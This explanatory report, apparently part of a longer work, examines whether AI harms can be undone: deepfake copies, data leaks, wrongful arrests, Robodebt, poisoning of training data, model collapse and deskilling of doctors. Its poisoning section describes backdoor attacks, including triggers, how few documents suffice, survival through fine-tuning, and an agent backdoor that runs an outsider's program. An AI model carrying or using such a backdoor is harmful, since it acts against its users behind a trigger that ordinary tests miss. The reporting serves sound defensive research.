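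More recent cases are less settled. Atherton lists a February 2025 collision in a San Francisco bike lane, in which two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed to a cyclist's injuries. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxis after one struck two pedestrians in December 2025. Waymo's own safety studies report that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If that holds elsewhere, driverless cars could reduce the total number of permanent injuries even though they cause some.

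### Why deletion at one site leaves other copies

In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues use the case to show the limits of controls on users, since the girls had never used the app. A youth court put 15 of the students on probation in 2024, but it could not retrieve the images.

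An image like this starts as one file. When the sender posts it to a group of 30 people, their phones may save it automatically. One member forwards it to another group, and another uploads it to a website, where visitors can save it too. Deleting the original doesn't remove the other copies. Anyone who has a copy can post it again, and people with a downloadable image model can make a new fake from the same photograph.

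Even a high removal rate leaves a good chance that a copy of an image survives. If there are 20 copies and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being removed, the chance that all 20 disappear is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Twenty copies are very few for an image that has reached the public internet. Removing most of them still helps, because fewer classmates and employers come across the image, but the victim has to live with not knowing who has it.

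The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also gave social networks and similar platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that fail to do so.

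The word "identical" matters because platforms commonly look for copies with a hash, a short code computed from a file, and an ordinary hash changes if someone crops the image or saves it in another format. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, though it sometimes matches unrelated images. The removal duty does not cover email or pictures saved on phones, and a foreign website may ignore American law. Removal also depends on someone finding and reporting the image, which is a heavy task for anyone targeted in the 1.8 million sexualised images that Grok reportedly made.

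Prosecutors have begun to use the criminal part of the Act. Atherton lists two cases, including one against a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. The removal duty is too new to have produced much evidence, but an experiment from 2024 suggests that legal pressure can speed up removal. Researchers led by Li Qiwei at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. US copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on notices, and the new Act gives them one for intimate images. The experiment tested removal only from X and did not follow copies elsewhere.

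Repeated uploading can keep a harm going even after a court intervenes. A machine-written summary from August 2026 in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that scammers used deepfakes of the Polish businessman Rafał Brzoska and his wife in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that such advertisements kept appearing despite court orders against Meta, which owns both sites. In terms of the stock equation, new copies were arriving at least as fast as Meta was removing old ones.

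### Exposed faces and medical notes

The same monitor describes a data leak at ClarityCheck, a US service that uses AI to search for people by their faces. A wrong setting let anyone open online storage holding more than 9 million facial images, including children's. The images had been open for months before someone restricted access. Correcting the setting could not retrieve any copies made in that time, though exposure alone doesn't prove that anybody made one.

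Leaking a labelled photograph of someone's face is worse than leaking their password, because a bank can issue a new password within minutes. Anyone who has the photograph can keep using it to identify the person in other pictures. Improvements in face recognition may make an old photograph more useful, so the eventual harm depends partly on software that did not exist when the leak happened.

Medical records have the same problem. The clearest example, which did not involve AI, is the breach of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider. In 2018, an intruder copied therapy notes on tens of thousands of patients. Two years later, an extortionist demanded money from the company and then from individual patients, and published some of the notes. Securing the server in 2020 could not make those notes private again. An AI service that stores conversations about health would expose its users to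 the same danger, and it may hold far more detail than a therapist writes down.

### What a study of 1,331 incidents involving children found

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, apart from a first batch used to develop the categories, and settled their differences by discussion. In each incident, they looked for one harm to an individual, one wider harm and the failure that most directly led to the harm.

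The most common individual harms concerned dignity and the way a child was depicted (475 incidents, or 36 per cent), followed by psychological harm (409, or 31 per cent). There were 135 cases of harm to autonomy and 85 of harm to physical health. The largest single type was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, and sexual exploitation accounted for another 131. Psychological harms included 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The reports of 112 incidents lacked enough detail to assign an individual harm.

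Only 196 incidents, or 15 per cent, were caused mainly by a failure of the model itself. In 779 cases, or 59 per cent, the main failure was in how people designed, deployed or supervised the product. Another 297 were cases of misuse. In one of the model failures, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed him. A better detector would make such mistakes rarer, but requiring someone to look at the picture before armed officers respond would also protect students from the mistakes that remain.

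The figures on causes are less reliable than those on harms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the coders reached 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes, and researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The study also provides little evidence of how often children suffer each harm. Journalists can report a fake nude or an arrest as an event, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event to report. Jiao and colleagues warn that sexualisation may top the list for this reason. Its prominence still matters here because sexualised images are among the harms that are easiest to copy and hardest to withdraw.

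### Wrongful arrests after false face matches

Face recognition systems use machine learning to turn a face into a set of numbers, then search a database for similar sets and return a list of possible matches. A false match does no harm if an investigator compares the pictures and discards it, but it becomes serious if police treat it as an identification.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter from a 2018 theft. During questioning he held the image next to his face to show that he was someone else, but he still spent about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, a rule it could easily have adopted before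 his arrest.

Atherton lists two more disputed arrests, of a woman in Maryland in 2021 and a commercial crabber in Florida in 2024. The Maryland case didn't enter the database until 2026. Nobody knows how many others there have been, because a suspect who never learns that police used face recognition can't challenge it.

### Years of false debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their income each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. The tax office would record A$26,000, so the scheme would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The government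 would then demand repayment of benefits she had been entitled to, unless she could prove her real income, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The scheme began in July 2015, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. The date the error was recognised is debatable, because lawyers in the social services department had doubted in 2014 that the method was lawful, but a tribunal member first ruled against it in March 2017. Counting from that ruling, the detection delay was 20 months and the repair time was 32 months. Officials who could have stopped the scheme had the relevant information for most of the time it ran.

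In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. For years, its rules also made parents repay a whole year's benefit if they could not document a small part of the costs, so a missing receipt could leave them owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning risk model, with nationality as one of its inputs, to select applications for closer checks. But officials decided on the accusations, and some investigations began without the model, so the scandal cannot be attributed entirely to AI.

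*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the scandal as an example of an incident whose start and end are hard to date. It is unclear when the faulty software came into use, and the effects on families continued after the accusations had stopped. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's methods in 2017, but a parliamentary inquiry did not set out the full injustice until December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

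| | Detroit arrest | Robodebt | Dutch benefits scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Machine learning, with a human decision to arrest | Simple automation | Harsh rules and human decisions, with a machine-learning model from 2013 |
| Start | January 2020 (arrest) | July 2015 | Disputed; risk model from 2013 |
| Recognition | Within two weeks | March 2017 (tribunal) to November 2019 (government) | 2017 (ombudsman) to December 2020 (parliament) |
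| People affected | 1 | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 recognised parents |
| Repayment and compensation | $300,000 | About A$751 million repaid; A$112 million and then A$475 million agreed as compensation | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
| Losses that money did not restore | 30 hours in custody and a public arrest | Years of distress; deaths | Broken relationships, lost homes, time apart from children |

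Robodebt became a national scandal as it reached more people, though the average demand was not enormous and the error in each case didn't have to get any worse. The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. If the scheme had added people evenly over 52 months, it would have reached more than 8,000 new people a month. At that rate, stopping it after two months would have limited the harm to about 17,000 people, and each extra year added about 100,000. The actual pace was uneven, but the number of people harmed still grew as the scheme continued.

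Delay also made individual cases harder to repair, since a refund five years late does not undo an eviction or a high-interest loan. A royal commission into Robodebt heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

Paeth and colleagues note that many children from the affected Dutch families went into foster care. The link to the false accusations is disputed. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. But if a family's debts did contribute to a child's removal, €30,000 in compensation could not restore the years the parents lost with that child.

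### What victims receive

Compensation on this scale is unusual, at least in public records. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined all 1,060 complete incident entries submitted to AIAAIC before December 2024. They developed a list of ten kinds of response from 200 of the entries, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for them in the whole set. The model matched human labels for the type of response 87 per cent of the time in a test sample of 200.

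The people or companies responsible for the harm made a public statement in 541 cases, or 51 per cent. These statements included denials as well as apologies. Investigations followed in 357 cases and legal action in 176. Victims received money or another material remedy in 65 cases, or 6 per cent, although money would make little sense for some of the harms recorded.

In the published version, Xiao and colleagues report that 25 per cent of incidents led to a "remedy". In an earlier draft they reported 15 per cent, probably because they counted the removal of harmful content and products under "reform". Remedies include fines and criminal charges, and a fine usually goes to the state, so neither figure is the share of victims who got something back. For example, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police for using the face recognition service Clearview AI without proper authorisation,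 but the people in the photographs did not receive that money.

The 6 per cent figure is probably too low because, as with the larger study of responses to AI failures, news coverage misses some of what followed, including private settlements. Even recorded payments may be small. For example, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation.

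## Can poisoned or polluted training data be cleaned out?

If an AI model has learned something harmful from its training data, its developer can in principle remove the bad material and train a new model. For this to work, someone has to notice the fault and find the material that caused it, and the developer must still have the rest of the data.

A large language model learns most of what it knows in its initial training, called pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on much smaller sets of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Pretraining is harder to protect because nobody can read that much text.

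### How bad material gets in

In data poisoning, somebody plants material so that a model trained on it will misbehave. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test because those tests don't contain the trigger.

False material also gets into training data without an attacker. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that probably arose when software read two columns of a 1950s journal page as one. It later turned up in a few Iranian papers, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at the Queensland University of Technology found that several recent language models produced the phrase, while older ones such as GPT-2 did not. If researchers use these models to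 write papers, later models may learn the phrase from those papers.

AI-generated text returns to training data on a much larger scale because people publish it. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new web articles, although such estimates rely on imperfect detectors. The worry is that this text is less varied than human writing and repeats the errors of the model that wrote it, even though most of it isn't malicious and much of it is accurate.

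### From a comment box to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that outsiders add to a webpage, such as a reader's comment, would end up in training data. For a comment to get that far, the site has to accept it, a web crawler has to copy the page, software has to keep the comment when it reduces the page to plain text, and the developer's filters have to let the page through.

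The researchers used pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training collections. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance that a randomly chosen page has a comment section and that a comment inserted there could survive both steps.

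That is more than it sounds, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection. But no attacker could reach every page. Graf and colleagues worked with stored copies and posted nothing on live sites, some of which may block automated comments. Other developers' filters may be stricter than the ones they tested.

People could catch the planted material at several points. A site's moderator can delete a batch of suspiciously similar comments. The crawler's operator can compare successive copies of a page and flag new text. The developer can strip out comments, or give less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in. But the filters in the simulation, which assessed whole pages by their form, language and quality, passed pages with planted comments almost as often as pages with ordinary ones (5.5 against 7.2 per cent). Some developers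 also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison, such as nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

Removing a bad page before training takes almost no effort once someone has spotted it, but deleting it after training has no effect on the model. Testers who ask the model about the subject may still discover that it has learned something false. They are unlikely to find a backdoor unless they happen on the trigger, so it may go undetected for as long as the model is in use.

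### Why clean data does not dilute the poison

In an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stayed nearly constant as the model and its training data grew. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, so poisoning larger models, which train on more text, would require more material. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text).

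The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, training the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model at its standard data size and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so a twentyfold difference in clean data had little effect.

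The experiment only trained models to produce gibberish, a simple behaviour, so it does not show that 250 documents could make a model do something dangerous. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This behaviour is more serious, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually select more carefully than web text.

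Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning a model on a small poisoned set alone sometimes failed to create a backdoor. The same set reliably created one when they mixed in clean examples with the same task and format. The clean examples probably helped the model learn that the trigger distinguished the poisoned examples. An inspector who judges each example separately can therefore underestimate the effect of training on the whole set.

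### Whether later training removes it

Most people use models that have gone through several rounds of training after the initial one, so poisoning affects them only if it survives those rounds. In an early test, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write gibberish, reveal private instructions, favour certain products or false facts, and comply with harmful requests. The first three attacks still had measurable effects after fine-tuning on clean data, but the fourth, which was meant to defeat safety training, failed.

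Results from 2026 are mixed. Graf and colleagues used 0.1 per cent of the training tokens to plant a preference for one company over a rival. In a model with 65 million parameters, this raised the share of comparisons that favoured the chosen company by 18.6 percentage points, and fine-tuning reduced the effect to 7.4 points, about two-fifths of its original size. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6, about a seventh of its original size.

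Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that their attack succeeded more often on larger models. They poisoned only the initial training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run an outsider's program on the user's machine when a trigger was present. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for the one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

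The results may differ because of what the later training covers. A preference between companies affects ordinary answers, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change it. Clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond differently to that trigger. This is only a plausible explanation, since the two teams also used different models and later training.

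Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that it takes more poison to produce serious behaviour than gibberish. In one run they used 2,500 short documents, containing about as much text in total as Souly and colleagues' 250. With the weaker kind of trigger, the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, though that rate could still matter for an agent with millions of users. The poisoning did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and a clean one 58.3 per cent.

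### What the remedies cost and achieve

| Remedy | Cost | What the developer needs | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | Low per document, but it has to cover the whole collection | A way to recognise bad material | Good for recognisable subjects, weak against disguised poison |
| Further training | A small fraction of the initial training | The model's weights and suitable examples | Often stops the behaviour, but traces can remain |
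| Machine unlearning | Usually far less than retraining | Examples of the bad data, preferably most of it | Inconsistent |
| Retraining | The whole cost of training again | Clean data | Complete if the data are clean; otherwise the fault can return |

Filtering works best when the unwanted material has a recognisable subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model that resisted researchers' later attempts to teach it about biological threats because its developers had filtered text on the subject out of its initial training. Poisoned data can be about anything, which makes it harder to filter. *SafeTune* (2026) reports experiments on chip-design code in which filtering the fine-tuning data reduced a backdoor's success rate only from 94 to 91 per cent in one model and from 96 to 94 per cent in another. Even a filter that caught 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents,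 a good result for most purposes, would leave 250, which is as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model.

For general pollution, which lowers a model's overall quality without planting a particular behaviour, partial filtering is more useful. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the training data at random. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed

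Δ = C·ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A simple mathematical argument predicts that a = 2, in which case halving the corruption would remove three-quarters of the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number. If a were 0.5, for example, halving the corruption would remove only about 29 per cent of the damage. Both constants changed during training and rose with model size, so a developer can't simply apply the result from a small test model to a large one.

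Further training on clean text is the easiest remedy, but it works slowly, if at all. In Souly and colleagues' tests, at least 1,700 steps of it gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, saw no effect after 20 steps. They had more success training a model to ignore one known trigger, which also weakened some other backdoors, but unevenly. In one model, removing a backdoor that caused a switch to German also removed one that caused a switch to French, while backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived.

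A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor and then train it away, hoping that the first disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this 115 times. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of cases. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. However, the model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger. All the backdoors also came from fine-tuning, and those from initial training may be harder to remove.

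### Unlearning when some of the poison is missing

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the whole model. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different aims. "Untraining" aims for the model that would have resulted from training without the bad examples the developer has found. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, aims for the model that would have resulted from training without any bad examples of that kind, including those nobody has found.

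When someone asks a company to delete their personal data, untraining is enough because the company knows which records to remove. Poisoning usually calls for the stricter kind of unlearning. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer has found 600, even perfect untraining leaves a model that has learned from the other 400. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80 per cent of the manipulated data.

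Even when a developer has identified all the poisoned data, unlearning may not remove its effects. In *MUBox* (2025), which tested image models under this condition, the results varied with the type of poisoning. Pawelczyk (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that unlearning methods were "not yet ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also cites evidence that supposedly forgotten content can return after fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data.

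### Why retraining depends on records

Retraining erases everything the old model learned, but the new model learns from whatever is in the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can create the same backdoor again. Retraining therefore works only if the developer can separate good data from bad.

Poisoned data is much easier to remove if the developer has recorded where and when each document was collected. Suppose a developer learns in June that someone has been planting text on a group of websites since January. If the training collection includes the address and collection date of every document, the developer can drop everything collected from those sites after December, including documents that look innocent. Without these records, the developer has to recognise the poison by its content, which the first filter failed to do.

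The developer also needs a stored copy of the data from before the contamination. Collecting the pages again would not recreate it, because some have disappeared, others have changed and many new ones contain AI-generated text. Anyone who has downloaded a model without its training data can't retrain it at all. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this. They train the model briefly on similar corrupted examples, measure how its weights change, and shift the weights in the opposite direction.

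If records are missing, a developer can sometimes trace the poison from its effects. The method in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts from a faulty output, identifies training examples that probably caused it, and retrains the model without them. It worked against three kinds of poisoning in image models. Retraining a large language model can be much more expensive. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four servers, but a leading commercial model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

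### When models train on earlier models' output

Model collapse is the loss of quality when models train on text or images that earlier models produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later the text became repetitive or absurd. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits. Quality declined much less when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

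Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared training each generation of a model on only the newest synthetic data with training it on that data plus all the earlier data. They tested several kinds of model, including small language models, and derived the exact result for linear regression, where a model estimates coefficients from noisy examples.

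Let T be the number of examples in each generation's new batch and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error (beyond the unavoidable noise) of

b = σ²p/(T − p − 1).

If synthetic data replaces the old data each time, the error after n generations is

E(n) = n·b.

If the synthetic data is added to the old data, the error is at most

E(n) = b·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than b·π²/6, or about 1.64b.

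The two formulas differ because each new batch has a different weight. With replacement, every generation keeps the previous model's error and adds another b. With addition, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the estimate by about 1/n as much. Because the error measure is squared, the batch adds at most b/n².

For example, with ten coefficients, 111 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, b is 10/100, or 0.1.

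| Generation | Error if new data replaces old | Error if new data joins old, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.163 |

In the stock equation's terms, replacement makes the error accumulate but not compound, because a large existing error doesn't make the next addition any larger. A developer who has kept the original data can fully reverse the error by training a new model on that data alone, which brings the error back to b.

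Adding data does not fully solve the problem in practice. This approach keeps all the real data, but the training set grows with every generation and needs more and more computing power. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They call this lack of further improvement "collapse", though it is much less severe than a model producing nonsense.

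*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models, provides the most direct evidence on real training practice. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same quality five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The tests covered only one generation of synthetic data, so they don't show what happens after ten. The results suggest that developers can benefit from synthetic data if they select and mix it carefully. The risk is greater with AI text that enters unnoticed from the web, because nobody has chosen it or knows how much there is.

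### Poisoning and propaganda outside the laboratory

In the best-known early case, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, in March 2016. Users soon taught it to post racist abuse, which was easy to notice, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. There is little public evidence of successful poisoning in the initial training of a major chatbot, either because it is rare or because nobody has found it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI systems, of which 35.2 per cent targeted data. The paper warns that many attacks go unreported, and the figure does not show how many of these attacks harmed anyone.

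Propaganda is better documented. The Pravda network of about 150 websites republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so the group suggested that they might really be meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI models.

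NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots and found false claims in 5 per cent of the answers and references to the network in 8 per cent. NewsGuard's rate was probably higher in part because some of its prompts took the false claim for granted or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that the references appeared mainly in answers on narrow subjects with little reliable coverage, and they saw little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots.

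Neither test shows that the propaganda changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and several of those that NewsGuard tested cited Pravda sites directly. A company can correct that kind of error quickly by excluding the sites from its searches, but this won't remove a claim that the model learned in training.

False claims are also the contamination most likely to compound. A chatbot that has learned one can repeat it to anyone who asks about the subject, some of those people will publish the answer, and crawlers will collect it for the next model. Backdoors hardly spread this way because the behaviour they cause almost never appears without the trigger. Hu and colleagues saw it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger. A backdoor stays in a model for as long as people use the model, and the number of affected models grows if developers keep training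 on the same data. False claims accumulate if they spread faster than people correct them, but nobody has good measurements of either rate.

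## Do skills lost to AI come back?

People can practise a skill they have lost, and they usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. Recovery therefore depends on whether a person had the skill before AI took over the task and whether they still get the chance to use it.

### Four effects that look alike

If a hospital gives its doctors an AI system that marks suspicious spots on scans, a doctor may do worse while the system is on, by trusting a wrong mark. After months of using it, an experienced doctor may also do worse when it is off. This is deskilling in the strict sense, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines as the atrophy of a skill that someone previously had. A trainee who has always worked with the system may never learn to read scans alone. And if the hospital hires fewer trainees because the AI does their work, it may run short of specialists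 ten years later, even if no individual doctor has lost a skill.

Each effect needs a different kind of study.

| Effect | What researchers have to compare | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance while using AI | The same task with and without AI, assigned at random | The result doesn't show what people can do once the AI is gone |
| Loss of a skill | Unaided performance before and after a period of AI use, alongside people who never used AI | Without the second group, a change in patients or workload can look like lost skill |
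| Failure to acquire a skill | Beginners randomly assigned to learn with or without AI, then tested without it | A test on the same day doesn't show whether the beginners catch up |
| Shortage of trained people | Numbers hired, trained and qualified over many years | Employers also cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI |

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a formal measure called the "skilling effect", λ. It is the quality of people's unaided decisions after repeated AI assistance, minus what that quality would have been had they never received assistance. λ can be negative even when nobody has lost a skill, although the paper treats a negative value as a sign of deskilling. If a trainee's unaided accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent after using AI but would have reached 70 per cent without it, λ is minus 10 points. Only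 a test before people start using AI can distinguish this case from a real loss of skill.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

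Nineteen doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction of AI (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thought this extra work could explain the fall, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill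 in three months. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching, so it isn't possible to check whether they hurried. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for preventing cancer, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063).

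Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI lowered the doctors' unaided performance, which would make AI look better than it is in trials that compare examinations with and without it. But busier doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

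If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, because they were still using it on other days and may have got used to waiting for its marks. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

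| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. That would reconcile their result with the Polish one, but they did not test the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they can't show that there was a loss. The study could also have missed a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

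A longer Japanese study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that the doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and that those who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors may have improved for reasons other than AI.

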